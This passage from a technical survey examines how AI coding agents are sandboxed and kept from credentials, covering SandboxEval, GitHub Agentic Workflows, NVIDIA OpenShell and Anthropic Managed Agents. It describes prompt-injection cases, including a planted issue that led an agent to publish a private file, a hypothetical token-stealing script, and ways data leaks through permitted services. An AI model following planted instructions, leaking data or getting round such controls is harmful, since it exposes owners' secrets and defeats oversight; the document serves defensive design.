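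An operator can also pause sandboxes between uses. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a system that saves an idle virtual machine's state, shuts the machine down to free memory, and restores it at the next request. Pausing too often can cost more than it saves. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) calculates that under Amazon's pricing for small virtual machines, shutting the machine down after every tool call would cut the cost of running the sandbox by 65 per cent, but the charges for saving and restoring it would raise the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on.

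These choices matter most for short tasks. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that start-up times differed more than a hundredfold between the fastest hosted sandbox and the slowest full cloud virtual machine. For its more complex tasks, the gap between the two shrank to a factor of about 1.9.

### What SandboxEval found

Even a well-chosen sandbox can be configured carelessly. In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 tests that attempt actions malicious code might take, and ran them on an installation of Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in a container under gVisor, without administrator rights, with limits on computing resources and almost no network access.

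| Category | Tests | Outcome on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| System information | 10 | Code could read seven kinds, including environment variables, but not details of other users, their processes or hardware sensors |
| Directories | 6 | Code could list them, within the container |
| File metadata | 3 | Code could read ownership, permissions and attributes |
| Changing files and permissions | 17 | Code could write only in two areas, one for temporary files and one for information on its own processes |
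| Outside communication | 8 | All blocked |
| Dangerous operations, such as exhausting the disk or shutting down the system | 7 | All blocked |

Most of the information the code could read described only the container, so it did little to help the code reach the host. On an unprotected research laptop, by contrast, every attempt to communicate with the outside succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

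For safety, Rabin and colleagues often checked whether the code had permission to take a harmful action on Dyff and inferred the result, rather than carrying out the action. The tests therefore show whether an operator has configured the sandbox as intended, but not how well gVisor would withstand an attack on the Sentry itself.

The most serious finding was that some environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, contained keys. gVisor had worked correctly, but whoever configured the container had put the keys inside it, where any generated script could read them. Rabin and colleagues then reviewed whether the container needed those variables.

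## Keeping credentials away from generated code: GitHub Agentic Workflows and commercial platforms

A sandbox cannot protect keys placed inside it, like those in Dyff's environment variables. GitHub, Anthropic, Vercel and NVIDIA have each described a way to keep credentials outside the sandbox while letting agents use the services that require them. Each was describing its own product, and none published an attack test with its design.

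### From a bug report to a pull request

On GitHub, a software project keeps its code in a repository. People open issues to report bugs and pull requests to propose code changes, which a maintainer can review and then merge. GitHub Actions runs jobs automatically when something happens in a repository, and GitHub Agentic Workflows puts an agent into those jobs. GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows as a public preview on 11 June.

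Everything in an ordinary Actions job runs in one trust domain. GitHub's *Under the hood* says an agent there could read authentication secrets and contact any address. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reported that researchers obtained keys in this way from three popular coding agents running as Actions. Agentic Workflows instead aims to give the agent no secrets and no permission to change anything on GitHub.

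Suppose the battery researcher's group publishes its analysis code on GitHub and wants an agent to triage new issues and propose simple fixes. Someone reports that the code misreads temperatures given in Fahrenheit. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages that follow.

1. Before any issue arrives, a maintainer describes the task in ordinary language and lists what the agent may use. A compiler turns this into an Actions file. In strict mode, it rejects a workflow that would give the agent write permission.
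2. When the issue arrives, fixed software checks whether its author may trigger the workflow. It then cleans the text, for instance by removing links to unapproved sites.
3. The agent starts in a container. It reads the issue and the code, corrects a local copy and runs the tests. Three trusted containers support it: a firewall, a gateway that holds the credentials for its tools, and a proxy that can hold the key for its language model.
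4. The agent asks for a pull request. A component called safe outputs stores the request without carrying it out, and the agent exits.
5. Fixed filters check the kind and number of stored requests and remove secrets from their text. A separate job gives the proposed change to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets and malicious code and returns a pass or a fail.
6. After a pass, another job, which does have write permission, opens the pull request. A maintainer can then decide whether to merge it.

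The second AI agent, the detector, reads text that an attacker may have influenced. By default it uses the same kind of model as the first agent, so something that misled the first could also mislead the second. But the detector has no write permission, and its approval does not expand what the last job may do, so the workflow is no worse off with a deceived detector than with none.

In public repositories, the gateway also hides from the agent any content written by someone who is not an owner, member or collaborator, unless the workflow's author chooses a looser setting. This removes much of the untrusted text, but bug reports often come from strangers. A group that wanted the agent to investigate those reports would probably have to loosen the filter or have a trusted reviewer approve each one.

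Delaying every write until the agent has exited works well for a pull request, because the agent does not need the outcome. But in the overnight materials request, the planner needs to know whether each corrected job has failed. On a cluster, the check would therefore have to come between the planner's turns, as it does with the Command Gate in Bhattarai and Vu's Trinity. It would also have to be quick, whereas GitHub's check can take long enough to run a second model.

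### When one layer fails

GitHub divides these protections into three layers. The substrate layer isolates the running components from one another. The configuration layer determines which components exist, how they connect and which receive a token (a string that a service accepts as proof of permission). The planning layer splits the work into stages and limits what passes from one stage to the next.

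| Layer that fails | Example | What still protects the project |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | A flaw in the kernel lets the agent's code out of its container | Perhaps the separate write job, though GitHub guarantees nothing in this case |
| Configuration | The maintainer grants a token that reads too many repositories | Isolation between containers, and limits on the kind and number of writes |
| Planning | The filters and the detector pass a harmful change | Isolation, the firewall and the agent's lack of secrets; the maintainer's review before a merge |

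The substrate matters most because the other two layers rely on it. Code that escaped the agent's container could look for the credentials in the trusted containers or alter the stored requests before the write job received them. GitHub's threat model excludes hardware faults and side-channel leaks.

To run tests, the agent needs compilers and libraries installed on the machine, so GitHub lets the agent's container read much of the machine's disk and covers selected directories with empty ones. This weakens the boundary a little, because keeping secrets from the agent depends partly on whether every directory that contains them is covered.

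A test by the company Noma Security in July 2026 showed how a configuration failure can expose private data. Noma's workflow could read an organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post public comments. After reading a planted issue, the agent published the contents of a file from a private repository in a comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that GitHub's guardrails failed to prevent this. No credential left its container, and the agent used permissions that the workflow had given it, including permission to post comments.

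Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to both excessive permissions and the guardrail. If the agent's token had covered only the one public repository, the agent would have had nothing private to publish. The planning layer cannot make up for a token that grants too much read access, because a sentence copied from a private file may look like any other sentence in a comment.

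GitHub has not published how much time the extra stages add. It warns that workflows triggered by every pull request can build up large model bills unnoticed. The detection job adds to those bills because it also calls a model.

### How a proxy adds a credential to a request

GitHub's model proxy is a credential proxy, a broker that adds the secret to a request after the request leaves the agent's environment. Diamond Agent also keeps cluster credentials out of the model's prompt, but a credential proxy must also keep credentials from programs that the agent writes.

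NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source runtime that encloses an agent in a sandbox, includes such a proxy. Suppose the operator wants the agent to use GitHub. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes how the token travels:

1. The operator gives the token to OpenShell, outside the sandbox, together with a profile that lists the addresses where OpenShell may use it.
2. When the sandbox starts, OpenShell puts a meaningless placeholder in the environment variable where programs expect to find the token.
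3. A program reads the placeholder and puts it into a request to GitHub, just as it would with a real token.
4. The proxy intercepts the request. It first checks whether the network policy allows this program to contact this address. It then checks whether the token's profile covers the address.
5. If both checks pass, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.

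The second check matters when the agent is allowed to contact several services. For example, if the network policy also allows a file-sharing site and a program sends the GitHub placeholder there, the proxy refuses the request because the profile covers only GitHub's addresses. The proxy also refuses requests with an unknown or expired placeholder.

The operator can also give OpenShell a long-lived secret for obtaining short-lived tokens. OpenShell keeps the secret outside the sandbox and replaces each token when it expires.

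The proxy has to read a request before changing it, but most web traffic is encrypted. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for companies that run its coding agent, explains the usual solution. The operator configures the programs in the sandbox to trust a certificate that belongs to the proxy. The proxy can then decrypt each request, add the credential, and encrypt the request again for the real service. Because the proxy can read everything the agent sends through it, including unpublished results, its operator has to protect the proxy as carefully as the credentials.

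Anthropic also describes a way to avoid decryption, in which the operator supplies a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself. For example, the agent can ask the tool for the latest version of a repository, and the tool contacts GitHub with its own token. This takes more work for each service but can expose far fewer operations.

The guide lists several ways in which a proxy can fall short:

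- Some programs ignore the settings that direct traffic to a proxy. The operator has to redirect or block their connections at the network level.
- Anthropic's own lightweight sandbox does not decrypt traffic by default. It decides from the name of the site that the program supplies, so hostile code may be able to reach sites outside the list.
- A directory that the agent can only read may still contain passwords or keys. A proxy does nothing to protect those.

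The third limit affects the materials agent most, because researchers often keep keys in their home directories. If an operator installs a proxy but leaves the home directory readable, the proxy protects only the copies of the keys that pass through it.

### The planner outside the sandbox

A proxy keeps a program from reading a credential, but it does not separate the program from the planner that wrote it. Ubl and Arora (2026), in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, recommend that separation too. They write for Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes and computing for agents. They distinguish four actors in an agent system:

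| Actor | In the materials request | How far Ubl and Arora would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The language model with its context and tools | Not fully, because planted text can redirect it |
| Agent secrets | The model key and the cluster token | Dangerous if any other actor can reach them directly |
| Generated code | The analysis script | Least, because it can do anything its programming language allows |
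| Filesystem and environment | The workstation or login node | Needs protection from the agent and from the code |

Ubl and Arora treat the harness separately and would trust it with the secrets, because developers write, review and deploy it like any other service.

Putting the harness and the generated code in one sandbox protects the environment from both, but the code can then read whatever the harness holds. Adding a credential proxy stops the code from copying the secrets, though the code can still send requests through the proxy while it runs. Ubl and Arora therefore put the harness and the generated code on separate machines, and add a proxy if the code has to call outside services.

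Ubl and Arora point out that this division also suits the two workloads' different computing needs. Vercel charges for the harness only while the harness is using a processor, not while it waits for the model. They publish no measurements of the saving, and their prediction that this design will become the standard comes from a vendor.

Anthropic made the same change in Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for its customers. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how its engineers first put the harness, the sandbox and the session, which is a log of all that has happened, in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also struggled to diagnose faults, because opening the container could expose the customer's data.

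The security problem was that generated code ran in the same environment as the credentials. An attacker only had to plant an instruction that got the agent to read that environment, and could then use the tokens there to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens less authority, but judged that this relied on guessing what a model could not do with a limited token, and that the guess might prove wrong as models improved.

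In the new design, the harness runs outside the container and calls it as a tool, sending an operation's name and input and receiving text in return. If the container fails, the harness reports an error to the model, which can request a new container. If the harness fails, a replacement reads the session log and continues from the last recorded event.

Anthropic stores the tokens for outside tools in a vault. When the model calls one of these tools, a proxy identifies the session, fetches the right token and makes the request, so even the harness never receives the token. For code repositories, Anthropic originally used the token to copy the repository during sandbox setup, and configured the copy so that later updates worked without the agent handling the token. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes storing repository tokens in the vault as well.

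Either way, generated code may still be able to change the repository. With Anthropic's approach, the agent no longer needs to hold the token, but the sandbox still has the token's access. A group that wants to allow only reviewed changes would need something like GitHub's separate write job, or a token that cannot change the main version of the code.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's published figures concern speed. Before the change, every session waited for a container to start, even if it never ran any code. Afterwards, the model could begin at once. The median time to the first token fell by roughly 60 per cent, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5 per cent of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90 per cent. The larger fall among slow sessions suggests that container start-up had caused most of the very long waits.

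Anthropic gives these results only as percentages, from its own testing, so a reduction of 60 per cent could mean a fall from 5 seconds to 2 or from 50 to 20. Anthropic also does not say how many of the sessions ran code. Sessions that run no code gain the most, because they skip the container. For sessions that do run code, Anthropic now starts the container while the model is working on its first reply.

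The figures measure the wait for a first response, not the time to finish a task. In the materials request, saving a few seconds at the start would make no difference to simulations that run all night. Keeping the session alive when a container fails would matter more, but Anthropic has not published how often sessions failed before or after the change.

Customers can also run the sandbox on their own machines while Anthropic runs the harness. A university could do this to keep the researcher's files and generated code on its own network. The planner still receives the text that the sandbox returns, so a script that printed the unpublished conductivity values would send them to Anthropic.

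### The whole agent inside

NVIDIA's OpenShell sandboxes the entire agent. The harness starts inside the sandbox, along with its plugins, its tools and any code the agent writes. Each sub-agent gets its own sandbox, with limits it cannot exceed.

NVIDIA's reason is that operators should not have to trust the harness. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* notes that users can extend or replace parts of many harnesses. A harness designed to be modified is poorly suited to providing a security guarantee. NVIDIA also objects to making the sandbox a tool that a running harness calls, because the agent might choose not to call it.

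That objection depends on whether the harness gives the model another way to run code. In Managed Agents, Anthropic operates the harness, and generated code runs in the sandbox. If the harness offers no other way to run code, the model can run its script only in the sandbox. The objection is stronger on a researcher's workstation, where the harness may have a second command tool or a plugin that starts programs directly. The script could then run with the researcher's full authority.

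Anthropic recommends both placements in different settings. Its secure deployment guide covers companies that run Claude Code themselves, and every configuration in it puts the whole agent inside the boundary. In the guide, Anthropic also warns that stronger isolation can be slow, and estimates that programs that constantly open and close files may run 10 to 200 times slower under gVisor.

Secure Agent Workspace is NVIDIA's design for using OpenShell in a company. It requires a virtual machine for each user because containers share the host's kernel. The agent runs inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* treats running the agent outside it as out of scope.

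NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* describes how a company can adopt the design in two phases. In Phase I, controls around the virtual machine govern logins and network traffic, and a person reviews the agent's changes to important systems. Phase II adds OpenShell inside the virtual machine, with a policy that the company has digitally signed so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The same list of permitted addresses then applies both at the edge of the machine and around the agent.

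NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* states which controls should remain as an attacker gains more power:

| What the attacker controls | Controls left in Phase I | Added in Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions | List of permitted addresses, human review of writes, logs | Sandbox, credential proxy, a policy check on each call |
| A program in the agent's process | List of permitted addresses, limits on processes | Tighter limits on processes and system calls, credential proxy |
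| The virtual machine's operating system | Detection from outside, a switch that stops the machine, withdrawal of the user's login | Protection against changes to the signed policy; secrets stay safe if the proxy is outside the machine |
| The software that runs the virtual machines | Outside the design's scope | Outside the design's scope |

The table states design goals, and NVIDIA gives no results from attempts to defeat the controls. The protection in the third row depends on where the proxy runs, because an attacker with full control of the virtual machine could take the secrets from a proxy inside it. NVIDIA describes placing the proxy outside the machine for regulated industries, so other companies should check where theirs runs.

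NVIDIA also offers an option to enforce the network rules on a separate processor on the network card. Enforcement would then have its own compute domain as well as its own trust domain, since the rules on the card would still restrict an attacker who took over the main processor.

### One attempt to steal a token

Suppose planted text in the Fahrenheit bug report gets past the filters and leads an agent to write a script that looks for the project's GitHub token and sends it to a stranger. If the harness, the script and the token share one environment, the script can do both. The stranger can then use the token from anywhere until somebody revokes it.

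The table shows how the attempt differs between the two designs, assuming that Managed Agents keeps the token in its vault and that OpenShell runs in a Phase II workspace.

| | Managed Agents: planner outside | OpenShell: whole agent inside |
|---|---|---|
| Where the script runs | In a sandbox apart from the harness | In the same sandbox as the harness |
| What it finds | No token | A placeholder |
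| What happens if it contacts the stranger | The sandbox's network rules decide, but it has no token to send | The network policy refuses an unlisted address |
| What the hijacked agent can still do | Use the connected GitHub tools through the proxy | Send GitHub any request that the policy and the token allow |
| What else the script can reach | The files in its sandbox | The files in its sandbox, and possibly the harness's own data |

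Both designs should prevent the theft if their software works as described. They differ most in the last row. A script that shares a sandbox with the harness may be able to read the agent's conversation or alter the harness's settings. If the planner runs outside the sandbox, the script can influence it only through the text and files the script returns.

Like OpenShell, GitHub Agentic Workflows runs the agent and its generated code in the same container. GitHub warns that its model proxy does not check which program in the container sent a request. Generated code may therefore be able to use the language model at the project's expense, even though it can't read the key.

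Running everything inside the sandbox helps if an attacker subverts the harness itself, for example through a malicious plugin, because OpenShell would still confine the harness. In a design that trusts the harness, the plugin would run outside the generated code's sandbox, and the operator would need to limit it separately. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by keeping the tokens out of the harness too.

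An operator could combine the two by confining the planner in one sandbox and its generated code in another, with the credentials outside both. For the materials agent, the planner's sandbox could reach the model and the service that submits jobs, but the script's sandbox could reach neither.

### What an allowed service can still do

A hijacked agent that fails to steal the token can still use it through the proxy. The proxy checks where a request is going and which credential it needs, but not why the agent is making it. If the token has permission to delete code branches, a script can send GitHub a deletion request, and the proxy will supply the token as usual.

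The proxy shortens the period in which an attacker can act. Suppose a token is valid for 90 days and the agent runs for eight hours. A thief could use a stolen copy of the token for up to 90 days, but could misuse the proxied token only during the eight-hour session, and only at the addresses in the token's profile. The shorter period offers little protection against deletions, though, because a deletion takes less than a second.

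An agent can also send data out through permitted services. Anthropic warns that it can send data to any address on the list. The workflow in Noma's test did so through GitHub, which any agent that works on GitHub must be able to contact. NVIDIA has claimed that an agent in OpenShell cannot leak credentials or private data. The claim about credentials fits the proxy's design, but the claim about private data is too strong for any agent that can read such data and write to a permitted service. In a later account of the agent stack, NVIDIA acknowledges that policies can be wrong and that an allowed service can move data or create new computing resources outside the intended controls.

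Code on a newly started cloud machine runs outside the original sandbox, which is the same problem Slurm jobs posed for agent_sandbox.

The main defence is to narrow what each credential and tool can do. In Ubl and Arora's example, an agent that helps one customer should receive a tool that can look up only that customer. If the tool accepted any customer number, planted text could change the number. Likewise, the researcher could give the materials agent a tool that always submits to the battery project. If the tool accepted a project name, a hijacked planner could use another project's allocation without seeing a token.

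If a service does not offer narrow enough permissions, the operator can put a tool in front of it. GitHub, for example, lets an agent request a pull request but has a separate job create it. The workflow's author can also cap the number of requests, for instance at three pull requests per run. The cap would prevent a flood of useless proposals, but a maintainer would still have to notice any harmful ones.
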